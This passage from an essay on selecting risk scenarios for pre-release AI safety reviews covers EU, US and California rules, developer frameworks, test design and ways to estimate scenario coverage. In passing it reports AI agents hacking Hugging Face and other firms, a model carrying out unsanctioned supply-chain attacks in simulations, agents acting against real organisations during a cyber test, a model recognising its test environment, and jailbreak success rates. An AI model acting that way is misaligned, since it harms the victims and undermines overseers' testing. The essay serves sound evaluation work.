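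In November, the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, including how the companies had changed their risk assessments in response. It was still assessing the replies on 6 December. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could begin in December. The investigations would concern AI agents that hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and three other firms.

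Enforcement has therefore started with harms that have already happened. It is still unclear how the AI Office would treat a company that had tested its model carefully for the four fixed risks but made little effort to find others. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups and several researchers and politicians complain that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about test results. Checking the choice of tests would be harder, because the AI Office would need its own view of which risks matter.

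### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

ChatGPT now also falls under the Digital Services Act, the law for which Meßmer and Degeling wrote their method. The Commission designated it a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to start meeting the Act's duties for very large services, including assessing systemic risks.

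ChatGPT's DSA designation rests on its search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, well above the Act's threshold. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that it isn't settled whether the designation also covers the many conversations that involve no web search. They think there is a case for treating the chat function as one of the systems related to search that OpenAI has to assess.

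The difference affects the choice of scenarios. If someone in a crisis asks ChatGPT to search for ways to self-harm, the results clearly belong in the assessment. But if the same person talks to ChatGPT every night for months without triggering a web search, OpenAI could argue that the case falls outside the law.

ChatGPT is already in use, so most of this supervision will come too late for a pre-deployment review. But a new model behind ChatGPT's search could well count as a new feature that the Act requires a company to assess before launch. The Act's recitals encourage companies to involve users, affected groups and civil society in these assessments where appropriate. OpenAI could use Meßmer and Degeling's procedure for the search function with few changes. Independent auditors and researchers could then compare the resulting scenarios with what happened after the launch.

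### Executive Order 14409

The American federal government has chosen a single kind of risk. In Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, President Trump told agencies to measure how good AI models are at advanced cyber operations (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). A model that was poor at hacking but excellent at designing pathogens would not qualify for special attention under this order.

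The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency jointly develop classified benchmarks and a threshold for identifying "covered frontier models", in consultation with White House officials and the Commerce Department's standards institute. The NSA's director decides where the threshold lies after consulting other officials.

Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", organisations that get early access to strengthen their defences. All of this is voluntary, and the order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence or permit for new models. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that officials finished the framework by its August deadline. The White House had not published it as of 10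 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Even people who accept the focus on hacking have criticised the procedure. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, without outside experts who could catch mistakes. It recommends that government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. This would probably improve the tests, but it would not address the objection that their subject, which the president chose, is too narrow.

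A narrower ranking might have a place here, though a public ranking of all AI risks would not. The order also creates a clearinghouse where agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can work together to find and repair software flaws. Operators could use it to tell the agencies which attacks would hurt them most. For example, a rural hospital might fear losing its medication records more than its billing system, and the agencies could give more weight to tests on similar software. The operators wouldn't need to see the classified benchmarks, but they also couldn't check whether anyone had followed their advice.

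### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, a law that took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The strictest duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. In the framework, the company must explain how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it uses, how it uses outside assessors and how it reviews all this before release. The company must also publish a summary of its risk assessment when it releases a new model. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for a violation, including a failure to follow its own framework.

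The lawmakers chose the risks by defining "catastrophic". A risk counts only if the model would contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or an act such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

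The words "single incident" exclude many harms that ordinary people might rank highly. If a model's dangerous medical advice harmed 60 children in different towns over a year, that would be 60 incidents. A company may add such risks to its framework, but the law doesn't require it to do so or to consult anyone before writing the framework. The framework is public, however, so stakeholders can compare it with their own list of risks and ask the company about the gaps.

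### How developers choose risks in-house

Developers had started writing such frameworks before any law required them. They mainly use threat modelling, in which experts analyse step by step how a given actor or failure could lead to a given harm. (The Code calls this "risk modelling", because the other term has a specific meaning in cybersecurity.)

To attack a hospital, for example, criminals have to find a weakness in its network, break in, move from one computer to another and lock the patient records. For each step, the experts ask what stops most criminals today and whether a model could remove that obstacle. If many criminals can already lock files but few can find a new weakness, the experts will test whether the model can find one. They then decide how well the model would have to do before the company needs stronger safeguards.

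OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) sets out how the company decides which harms to test for. A risk must meet five conditions to become a "tracked category", for which OpenAI maintains threat models and tests. There must be a plausible path from the model to the harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the relevant ability. The harm must be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must be new, meaning that people couldn't cause it in the same way without advanced AI. It must also either happen immediately or be impossible to remedy.

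Three categories met these conditions: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI's staff make the assessment and may draw on outside specialists and the government. An internal safety group advises the company's leaders, who make the decisions.

These conditions make sense for a company that wants to prevent sudden catastrophes. They also exclude harms that build up slowly, such as people becoming dependent on a chatbot for companionship. The measurement condition is awkward because a risk can be serious even if nobody has invented a test for it. OpenAI puts some of these risks in a separate group for research.

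In the same version, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, which had been on its first list in 2023, and said other policies would cover it. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also starts from the paths by which a model could cause severe harm, and sets "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could become dangerous without extra safeguards. By contrast with OpenAI, Google DeepMind added a level for harmful manipulation in September 2025, two months after Samwald and colleagues had put manipulation on the Code's list of four risks.

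Within six months, one group of experts removed a risk from its main list and two other groups added a very similar one. They may all have understood the technology equally well, but they also had to decide how bad it would be if a model changed many people's beliefs, how much evidence was enough and which department should deal with the risk, and expertise helps with those questions without settling them.

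### The case for letting experts choose

The best argument for expert selection is that people without specialist training cannot recognize some dangers. A virologist knows at which step most attempts to make a biological weapon fail. Someone without that knowledge might worry about a model that lists dangerous viruses, information available in any library, and overlook one that helps with the difficult step. The Code reflects this concern by requiring test teams to combine technical skill with knowledge of the particular risk. It suggests a relevant doctorate or three years of work in the field as evidence of this expertise.

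Secrecy is another reason. If a scenario about a biological attack is specific enough to test, it is partly a set of instructions. A company can share it with a few specialists who have signed agreements and keep their computers secure, but can't sensibly hand it out at a public workshop.

Experts are also faster. A team with an existing threat model can begin testing on the first day it has access to a model, whereas the citizens' workshop in Kashiwa-no-ha took months. Using the same risk categories every time also lets the team compare a new model with the last one and notice a sudden jump in ability.

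These are good reasons to let experts design the tests, but weaker reasons to let experts alone decide which harms to prioritize. Specialists in biological weapons will naturally consider those weapons important, but may know nothing about how a pharmacist uses a chatbot during a busy shift. Experts who work for the developer may also hesitate to propose a test that could delay its product.

Secrecy applies mainly to attack methods. A nurse can tell a company that losing the medication records would endanger patients within hours, while losing the staff rota would be a nuisance, without knowing how anyone would break into either system. Much of this work can begin before the model exists, so the need for speed isn't decisive either. A group could rank harms to hospitals once a year, and a company could use the list for every model it released before the next ranking.

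The experts would still have to find out whether a particular model makes either attack more likely, because the nurse's ranking wouldn't show that. They might discover that the model is useless against the medication system but very good at getting into the rota.

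## Writing testable scenarios for a model with no fixed use

To test for the harm a nurse describes when she warns that losing the medication records would endanger patients, a tester needs to know who attacks the hospital, what they use the model for and what result would show that the model made a difference. Meßmer and Degeling could look up most such details for TikTok because the app was already in use. Reviewers of an unreleased model have to assume some of them, but developers who have signed the EU's code must still write scenarios.

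### What changes in the template

Auditors who fill in the five-part template for a platform can pick the affected party from its existing groups, such as viewers, creators and advertisers. An unreleased model has no users, so reviewers have to assume a product, such as the pharmacy's chat assistant, before they can name an affected party.

The affected party's characteristics are harder to study too. Auditors of TikTok can survey young adults in a crisis, but testers working before a release have to imitate them or find volunteers. Imitation takes little effort but is easy to get wrong. A tester may write three tidy paragraphs about feeling hopeless, while someone in a real crisis may type half a sentence and then switch to asking about bus times.

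The harm hasn't happened yet, so testers usually measure an earlier step, such as the wrong dose in the assistant's reply. The group has to write down which step the testers will measure and how often it may occur. Meßmer and Degeling left open how many self-harm videos are too many. Auditors of a running platform can perhaps settle that as they go, but leaving the limit open is riskier before a release, because a developer that picks it after seeing the result will be tempted to pick one that its model meets.

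"Platform involvement" needs the biggest change. On TikTok it might be a feed or a button, but for a model it can be a capability, a tendency or a deployment choice, each of which needs its own kind of test.

A capability is something the model can do if someone works hard to get it, such as finding an unknown flaw in a hospital's software. Testers have to try as hard as an attacker would, and one success may be enough to cause concern. A tendency is something the model does without being asked. In September 2026, for example, the AI Security Institute reported that in simulations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. (A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people's software relies on.) To measure a tendency, testers give the model ordinary tasks and count how often the behaviour occurs.

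A deployment choice is a decision by the developer or one of its customers, such as letting an app remember earlier conversations or letting an agent send emails without approval. Testers have to build a mock-up of the product to find the effects of such a choice, because questioning the model alone won't reveal them.

The macro impact is as hard to prove for a model as for a platform, but reviewers can at least estimate the scale. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer in one medical conversation out of 100,000. A tester who tries 1,000 conversations will probably see nothing wrong. But if people have ten million medical conversations with the model each day, it will give about 100 dangerous answers a day.

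The template also has no part for someone who means harm. Meßmer and Degeling's shorter examples do include such people, such as users who post bullying comments and businesses that advertise drugs no authority has assessed. But they describe this behaviour under the platform's involvement, as something the recommender or advertising system lets through. That works for a recommender, which may spread a harmful video regardless of its maker's skill. With a model, the attacker's skill and budget change the result, as with the teenager and the criminal gang. The AI Security Institute showed that raising the limit on an AI agent's computing power changes how capable the agent appears and how hard a task it can solve.

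So the adapted template needs a part for the actor, covering what they want, what they know, what they can spend and how they reach the model. It should also accept "nobody" as an answer. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, distinguishes security, which protects a system from hostile outsiders, from safety, which protects the world from the system. She thinks threat modelling suits security better than safety, and would treat a threat as one type of hazard within a wider safety assessment. A group that started every scenario with an attacker would miss the parent who asks the pharmacy's assistant about a fever, because she means no harm.

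### The operational design domain

In a paper for the security company Trail of Bits, Heidy Khlaaf raises a more basic objection to reviewing general-purpose models, based on a concept from automated driving. A car's operational design domain is a description of the conditions in which engineers designed it to drive itself, such as the types of road and the weather. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets or in a storm, and the description specifies which of these conditions the engineers meant to cover.

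General-purpose models have no such description. Khlaaf argues that their safety is intractable to assess because they have too many applications, each with its own risks. She draws a comparison with aviation, where regulators approve a specific aircraft design against set requirements. They have no standard way to approve a generic vehicle for every purpose, and she sees no reason why AI assessors should have to solve that problem first.

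Reviewers can't work out the missing conditions from the model's design either, because, as Khlaaf points out, the design determines how a model learns but not what it learns.

Her remedy is a separate risk assessment for each intended use. The assessors would describe the application, the people involved, the part of the system that could lead to harm, any relevant protected characteristics such as age or disability, and the assets at stake. They would do this even when several uses share a risk, because its causes and consequences may differ. A wrong answer about a medicine might come from an old price list in a pharmacy but from a misread lecture in a nursing school. The pharmacy's customer may take the medicine, while the student will probably just lose a mark.

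This argument is strong for accidents. The claim that a model gives the right dose means little until someone specifies who receives the answer, in which language, and with what other information on the screen. The argument is weaker for deliberate misuse, because criminals would ignore a developer's declaration that a model is only for office work. To assess that danger, reviewers need to know the worst the model can do, whatever its developer designed it for. Well-meaning people also use models outside the intended conditions. For example, a parent with a feverish toddler may well ask an office tool for medical advice.

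### Assuming a set of likely deployments

Reviewers can also assume some conditions of use. Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar (2024), in *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI*, describe two ways to assess a model apart from its applications. One is to examine the model itself, for example by checking whether its training data are complete, though this can be impractical or too expensive when the dataset is large. The other is to test the model in several use cases and combine the results. They admit that choosing the use cases is hard.

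A review might assume uses such as a homework tutor, a pharmacy's assistant, a programming agent, a companion app and a customer help line. A developer that has sold earlier models can base this list partly on its rough knowledge of what customers built with them.

But the number of tests grows quickly. Six scenarios in each of five deployments make 30 tests, and the review team with four working days had time for six. Averaging the results across deployments can also hide a failure in one of them. If the model passes 99 per cent of its tests in four deployments and 60 per cent in the pharmacy, the average is still 91 per cent. The reviewers should therefore report each deployment separately.

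Companies may also build products that nobody put on the list. If a debt collector builds a telephone agent on the model after its release, the review will contain no evidence about that use, but the debt collector may still tell its customers that the model passed a safety review. The developer knows better than outsiders what its own customers are likely to build, but it may prefer to leave out products that would embarrass it.

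Even so, writing down an assumed deployment is better than testing the model "in general". A tester who sends questions to the bare model has also assumed a deployment, probably without noticing. That deployment has no instructions from a customer and no memory of earlier chats. If the reviewers state their assumptions, the pharmacy can compare them with its own product and see what it still has to test.

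### Model audits and application audits

Some scenarios are better left for a later audit. Mökander and colleagues divide the auditing of generative AI into three layers. A governance audit examines the developer's procedures and lines of responsibility. A model audit examines the model after its initial training but before it is adapted for a product. An application audit examines a product built on the model, and continues while people use it. They argue that developers should take precautions against risks they can reasonably foresee at the stages they control, and they reject as a false choice the view of critics who think only the applications need auditing.

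They recommend that a model audit test characteristics that relate to a specific risk, carry over predictably from the model to products built on it, and can be measured with available methods. The second condition often determines whether a characteristic is suitable for testing.

The scenario in which a criminal gang uses a model to break into an electricity company suits a model audit. A model's ability to find flaws in software will carry over into many products, and the gang may well use the model directly instead of through a product.

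The scenario about a toddler's fever medicine belongs mainly in an application audit, because the pharmacy's setup can change how often its assistant gives wrong doses. The pharmacy may give the assistant a table of correct doses, which would prevent many errors, or an outdated table, which would cause new ones, so a good result for the model doesn't show that the pharmacy's assistant is safe. Model auditors should still count wrong doses, because a model that often gets them wrong is a poor basis for any pharmacy's assistant.

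In a third scenario, a tester discovers on Friday that an important safeguard fails, and can't find anyone with the authority to postpone Monday's release. Questioning the model wouldn't reveal this problem, but governance auditors could find it by reading the company's procedures and asking staff who can postpone a release. They don't need the finished model, so they can do this months ahead, although they need a lot of access to the company's documents and staff.

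A stakeholder group will probably write many scenarios like the pharmacy one, because people know their own workplaces and homes. Reviewers could test the part of each scenario that concerns the model and give the rest to the companies that build products on it. Dropping these scenarios as untestable would waste the group's time. Mökander and colleagues suggest that the findings of model audits can inform licensing agreements. A developer could, for instance, require pharmacies to test the doses an assistant gives before they open it to the public, though someone would still have to check that they did.

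### A worked example: emotional dependence

"People may become emotionally dependent on the model" is a very vague statement of a risk. The risk is also hard to review before release, because dependence may build up over months and no single reply causes it. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

The group first decides what dependence would look like. It might choose a person who talks to a chatbot instead of seeing friends and finds it hard to stop. Then it asks how the model could contribute. The model might flatter the person or discourage them from leaving the conversation, and the group picks the second behaviour because it is easier to recognise.

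| Part | What the group writes down |
|---|---|
| Actor | Nobody means harm, but the company that runs the app earns more when users stay longer |
| Affected party and characteristics | A 19-year-old student who has just moved to a new city and has few friends there |
| Assumed deployment | A companion app that remembers earlier chats and instructs the model to be warm |
| Model's contribution | A tendency to discourage the user from ending a chat to see other people |
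| Harm | She spends less time with other people and becomes lonelier |
| Measurable outcome | The share of test chats in which the model's reply discourages her from leaving |
| Threshold | Less than 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence |
| Wider effect | More isolation among young adults |

The testers build a simple copy of the app and prepare 300 chat histories. They can write these themselves, or have another model play the student and then check the histories by hand. Each history ends with the student saying that she is going out with people from her course. Two raters who don't know which model they are judging then label the model's reply. They would pass a reply like "Have fun, tell me about it tomorrow" and fail one like "They don't know you the way I do".

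The histories must differ, or the testers will mostly learn how the model responds to one sentence. The AI Security Institute has found that the phrasing of a user's message affects a model's sycophancy, its tendency to tell people what they want to hear. A model's clinginess may well depend on phrasing too.

The number 300 follows from the threshold. If the model's true failure rate were 1 per cent, the chance of seeing no failure in 300 chats would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent. Testers who see no failure can therefore conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is below 1 per cent. With only 100 chats, they could rule out rates above about 3 per cent. To allow one failure and still pass the model, they need about 470 chats and should decide this in advance. The calculation assumes that the test chats are a fair sample of those the app will produce, which is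 hard to ensure.

If the model fails, the developer could retrain it, or forbid companion apps to use it until it passes. The group should agree on the consequence along with the threshold. Otherwise the developer may see a failing result of 4 per cent and decide that it's acceptable.

Passing this test would show that one suspicious behaviour is rare, not that the app is harmless. To learn whether the behaviour makes people lonelier, researchers would need a controlled study. They might give 400 adults a companion app for four weeks. Half would get replies that encourage them to go out, half would get the model's ordinary replies, and the researchers would compare how many hours a week each half spent with other people. Such a study takes longer than outside evaluators usually have, yet four weeks may still be too short for dependence to develop. An ethics committee would also probably exclude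 people in a crisis, who may be most at risk.

The developer could run the study on its previous model, well before the next review. If the study showed that discouraging replies matter, testers could count them in each new model within days. Otherwise, the group would know to look at something else, such as the flattery.

Changing one part of the scenario can change the test it requires. If the company running the app instructs the model to make users feel guilty about leaving, the actor now has a bad motive, and the testers should write such instructions and see whether the model follows them. If the harm comes when the developer retires the model and the student loses her companion overnight, the cause is a deployment choice. The testers can't assess that choice by talking to the model, so they would do better to ask the developer for its retirement plan.

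### Which platform audits work without users

Meßmer and Degeling describe eight kinds of audit. At least as they apply them to platforms, several of these audits need people who already use the system.

| Kind of audit | Does it need live users on a platform? | Closest equivalent before a model's release |
|---|---|---|
| Code and data | Not for the code, but user data need users | Inspecting the code and training data |
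| Document | No | Reading design documents and internal test results |
| Architecture | Not to check a design, but yes to measure its effects | Examining the filters and monitors around the model |
| Sock puppet | Yes, because recommendations depend partly on other users | Simulated users who chat with the model |
| API | Usually, because the data come from users | Sending the model questions automatically |
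| Scraping | Yes | None |
| Crowd-sourced | Yes | None until a small group gets access |
| User survey | Yes | Questions to study participants or to users of an earlier model |

An API lets one program make requests to another. Platform auditors use APIs to collect data. Dhiraj Murthy, for example, used YouTube's to study whether the site recommended videos related to the terrorist group ISIS. He could still find such videos in 2016, though not easily, and by 2020 YouTube appeared to have acted against them. His study depended on data from years of uploads and viewing. A model's API returns the model's own answers, so a tester with access can send 100,000 questions before the model has any customers.

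Sock puppets also adapt well. A programmed account on YouTube gets recommendations that depend partly on what millions of other people watch, whereas the student in the companion app can be simulated without simulating other users. But Meßmer and Degeling warn that sock puppets reflect their makers' assumptions about how people behave, and that some recommender systems might detect them and respond differently. Models may also detect tests and change their behaviour. In April 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent in one of its sealed test environments had identified the institute by name.

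Reading the code is less useful for a model than for a platform, because most of a language model's behaviour comes from its training. Even on a platform, the code won't show auditors the risks that come from how people use the service.

The biggest loss in testing before a release is that auditors cannot use crowd-sourced audits, scraping or user surveys, which draw on people's experience and can show auditors problems they didn't expect. An auditor who was thinking about self-harm might learn from a survey that TikTok's users fall into debt. Nearly every test before a release starts from something a tester has already thought of.

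### What reviewers can measure before release

Benchmarks are the quickest option, since testers can give the same tasks to each new model. They suit capabilities better than slow social harms, but even capability scores need careful interpretation. The company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates for Sol of 14 per cent on easy challenges, 15 per cent on medium ones and 17 per cent on hard ones. Astra's rates were 63, 30 and 39 per cent, and neither model solved any of the most difficult, "elite" challenges.

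Astra made clear progress, but both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones. Chance may explain some of this. People may also not be very good at guessing what a model will find difficult. If they aren't, a group that writes only scenarios it considers easy for an attacker could miss the dangerous ones.

In red teaming, people or programs try to provoke behaviour that the developer wants to prevent. OpenAI used jailbreaks, tricks for getting round a model's safeguards, to ask for forbidden help with hacking. It reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. That is a large improvement, but Astra still didn't refuse about one request in twelve, and a determined attacker can keep trying.

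Khlaaf objects to the term "red teaming" in AI testing. In cybersecurity, a red team stages an attack to find out whether an organisation notices and responds. AI testers mostly probe a model for harmful outputs, which she would call boundary or stress testing. Testers who get a harmful answer learn something about the model, but not whether anyone at the company would notice a real attacker getting the same answer.

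Controlled studies with people can detect harms that the other methods miss. In December 2025, the AI Security Institute published large-scale experiments in *Science* on how conversational AI persuades people. Only an experiment with people could show whether they changed their minds, though a benchmark could have counted the arguments a model produced. The drawback is that such studies take time, as the study of companion apps did.

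Staged release lies between testing and ordinary use. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, describe it as starting with few users and applications, then widening access as monitoring increases confidence in the model's safety. Surveys and donated data become possible at this stage. But the first users are often programmers and enthusiasts, who may have little in common with a lonely student, and the model could actually harm them.

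Reviewers can also put a model into a simulated environment, such as a copy of an office network, and watch what it does over many steps. This comes closest to acting out a scenario, but a realistic test of a dangerous model needs very secure containment. In 2026 the AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine cyber tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

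### The Zero Energy cyber range

A cyber range is a simulated network that testers let a model attack. The AI Security Institute's earlier ranges contained a chain of weaknesses that its experts had planted for models to find. One of these ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company. The institute reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of its ten attempts.

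The institute then built a much harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted way in. It wanted to test whether a model could find and use a route into a company network by itself, even after experts had analysed the likely threats and reviewed the design (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the range took five months to design, build and secure. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

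GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before.

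Twelve successes out of twelve are unlikely to be luck, since a model that succeeded 78 per cent of the time would have only about one chance in twenty of such a run. The test conditions are a bigger reason for caution. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the testers had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. The result therefore fits a scenario in which attackers have stolen the model or found a reliable way round its safeguards, but it is much weaker evidence of what a teenager with an ordinary account could do.

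Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that nobody was defending the network and that an error in the setup gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. An electricity company with a good security team might notice an intruder within 15 hours. To test that scenario, the institute would have to add defenders.

OpenAI already had a threshold for judging a result like this. It defines a model as "Critical" for cybersecurity if the model can do either of two things. The first is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. The second is to devise and carry out new attack strategies against well-protected targets when given only a general goal. The institute said its results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models had reached this level. Because the test used one simulated company, not many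 real systems, the evidence bears mainly on the second ability.

The institute tested an unreleased version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. It could do so much in four days because it had built the range beforehand, and a stakeholder group could also prepare its scenarios early. But a test prepared early can still become too easy sooner than expected. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, said they had expected Zero Energy to remain difficult for a lot longer. The newest models now succeed every time, so the range can distinguish them only by time and cost.

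As a scenario, Zero Energy has a clear deployment, outcome and threshold, but no particular victim. A hospital can't learn from the result whether an attacker would reach its medication records or only the staff rota. Finding out would require someone to build a range that resembles a hospital and ask the nurse what to put in it.

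## Whether the list of scenarios covers the risks that matter

A nurse can tell reviewers what an attack on a hospital would do, but only if someone thinks to ask about hospitals. Nobody can check directly whether a list includes most of the risks that matter, because that would mean counting risks that nobody has named. But reviewers can look for gaps, estimate their size, and learn from experiments which risks different people tend to overlook.

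### Kinds of harm, uses and affected groups

A list of scenarios might cover the kinds of harm a model can do, the uses people make of it, or the groups it affects. It can cover one of these well and the others badly.

Suppose a group writes ten scenarios in which a model gives wrong information to a parent, a taxpayer, a law student and seven other users. The list covers many uses but only one kind of harm. It also leaves out people harmed by someone else's use of AI, such as a classmate shown in a fake sexual picture or a job applicant rejected by a company's AI. A group that concentrates on a companion app might list many harms, including loneliness, overspending, leaked secrets, blackmail and encouragement to self-harm, but only to young adults using that app.

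In a survey reported in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025), 32 per cent of practitioners said their system affected people who don't use it, but only 11 per cent had involved any of them.

Reviewers can find some gaps by sorting the scenarios under headings, but a list can cover every heading and still miss most combinations of them. With five kinds of harm, five uses and five affected groups, there are 125 possible combinations of a harm, a use and a group. Five well-chosen scenarios could cover all 15 headings and leave 120 combinations without a scenario. Many of those would be far-fetched, and nobody has time to test them all. Organisers can still use an empty heading to decide whom to invite next.

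Some harms are missing because they are hard to write as scenarios. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, built a survey from a catalogue of the ways generative AI fails. They left out the technology's demands on resources because these don't tend to show up in a single incident between a user and a chatbot. A reviewer who writes risk scenarios will have the same difficulty with electricity use. To include such harms, a group has to record them separately and ask the developer for figures.

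### Two ways to estimate what is missing

Biologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate how many fish live in a lake without counting them all. For example, they might catch 40 fish, mark them and put them back, then later catch 30 and find that 12 have marks. Since 40 per cent of the second catch is marked, the 40 marked fish are probably about 40 per cent of all the fish, so the lake holds about 100.

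Reviewers can estimate the total number of risk scenarios by having two groups list them without seeing each other's work. If one group lists 40, the other lists 30 and 12 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 12 = 100. Together the groups have listed 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 distinct scenarios, or about 58 per cent of the estimated total.

This figure is rough because an overlap of only 12 gives the total a standard error of about 19, so the true number could easily be 70 or 130. The estimate also depends on which scenarios a reviewer treats as the same. One group may have written about a toddler who gets an adult dose of fever medicine, and the other about a child who gets too much cough syrup. A reviewer who counts such pairs as matches might find 18 instead of 12. The estimated total would then fall to 67 and the coverage would rise to 78 per cent, even though the two lists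 are unchanged.

Good-Turing estimation needs only one group. Suppose 50 people write down 200 suggestions on separate slips, and 30 of the slips contain a risk that appears on no other slip. The chance that the next suggestion will be new is then about 30 / 200, or 15 per cent. This is because any of the 200 slips could equally have arrived last, and the last slip would have been new only if its risk appeared on no other slip, which is true of 30 of them.

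The estimated chance that the next suggestion will name a new risk helps the organisers decide when to stop collecting suggestions. At 15 per cent, another 20 suggestions would add about three new risks, which is probably worth an afternoon. At 1 per cent, they would do better to ask different people. The estimate doesn't measure how many risks are missing. At 15 per cent, the missing risks could be a few that people mention fairly often or thousands that hardly anyone mentions.

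This works only if participants write alone. In a workshop where everyone can see the notes on the wall, people avoid repeating each other, so nearly every risk appears only once. The formula then gives a probability close to 1 that the next suggestion will be new, even if the group has run out of ideas.

### Why groups that think alike seem to cover more

Capture-recapture assumes that the groups find their scenarios independently. If they have the same training and read the same news, they will think of the same risks and miss the same ones. When one group lists 40 scenarios and the other lists 30, the estimate changes with the overlap as follows.

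| Scenarios on both lists | Distinct scenarios found | Estimated total | Estimated coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67 | 400 | 17% |
| 12 | 58 | 100 | 58% |
| 24 | 46 | 50 | 92% |

Two teams of programmers might well find 24 of the same risks. If there are really 100 risks, the teams have found 46 per cent of them, but the calculation puts their coverage at 92 per cent. A team of nurses and a team of programmers might have only three in common. Together they would have found far more risks, but their estimated coverage would be very low. A large overlap between similar groups is therefore weak evidence that a list is nearly complete.

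Good-Turing estimation has the same weakness, because it predicts the next suggestion from the same sort of person. An experiment in *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* (Fröhling, Giaconia et al., 2026) shows how misleading this can be. A language model played six people with different attitudes to AI, from alarmed to enthusiastic. Each simulated person worked through a Futures Wheel, a brainstorming method in which participants name the immediate consequences of something, then the consequences of those, and so on. The exercise covered a companion chatbot, a talking toy, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and an imaginary app that matches people who want to die with services that would help them.

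They repeated the simulation 30 times for each product. Few new risks or benefits appeared after about 20 runs, but the list was still incomplete. Seven specialists reviewed 85 of the simulated risks for the toy, the griefbot and the death app, and added 19 more. The simulation had therefore found at most 82 per cent of the combined list, and the specialists had probably missed some risks too.

One specialist asked what would happen if a child told the toy that someone was hurting them, and whether a school or the police would hear of it. Others worried about a grey market in lethal drugs, and about children's grief when a company discontinued a toy they loved. The specialists also mentioned electronic waste. Fröhling and colleagues had found that all three language models they tried produced almost nothing about the environment, so further runs would probably still have missed environmental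 risks.

### Rare and severe harms

Capture-recapture gives every scenario equal weight. If a list covers 58 of 100 risks, the 42 missing ones may all be trivial, or one of them may be worse than all the rest combined.

The list probably omits the worst scenarios, because people tend to name what they have seen or read about. If one person in 20 would think of a certain harm, a group of 50 has a 92 per cent chance of including someone who names it. If only one person in 1,000 would think of it, the chance is about 5 per cent. A severe harm that has never happened, or that only a virologist would recognise, is likely to be one that very few people would think of. Fröhling and colleagues also cite psychological research showing that people often neglect very unlikely but catastrophic events.

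Good-Turing estimation is little help in detecting whether a list omits a severe harm that few people would name. It estimates the chance that the next suggestion will be new, and a harm that one person in 1,000 would name adds little to that chance, however many people it could kill.

Organisers could invite thousands of people, but it would be cheaper to ask a few with relevant expertise. This supports the approach of the EU's Code of Practice, which puts four very severe risks on every company's list in advance. A stakeholder group could add to such a list and make its scenarios more realistic. Having the group start without a list would be unwise, because everyone in it might overlook a severe risk such as pathogens.

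### Scenarios written by laypeople

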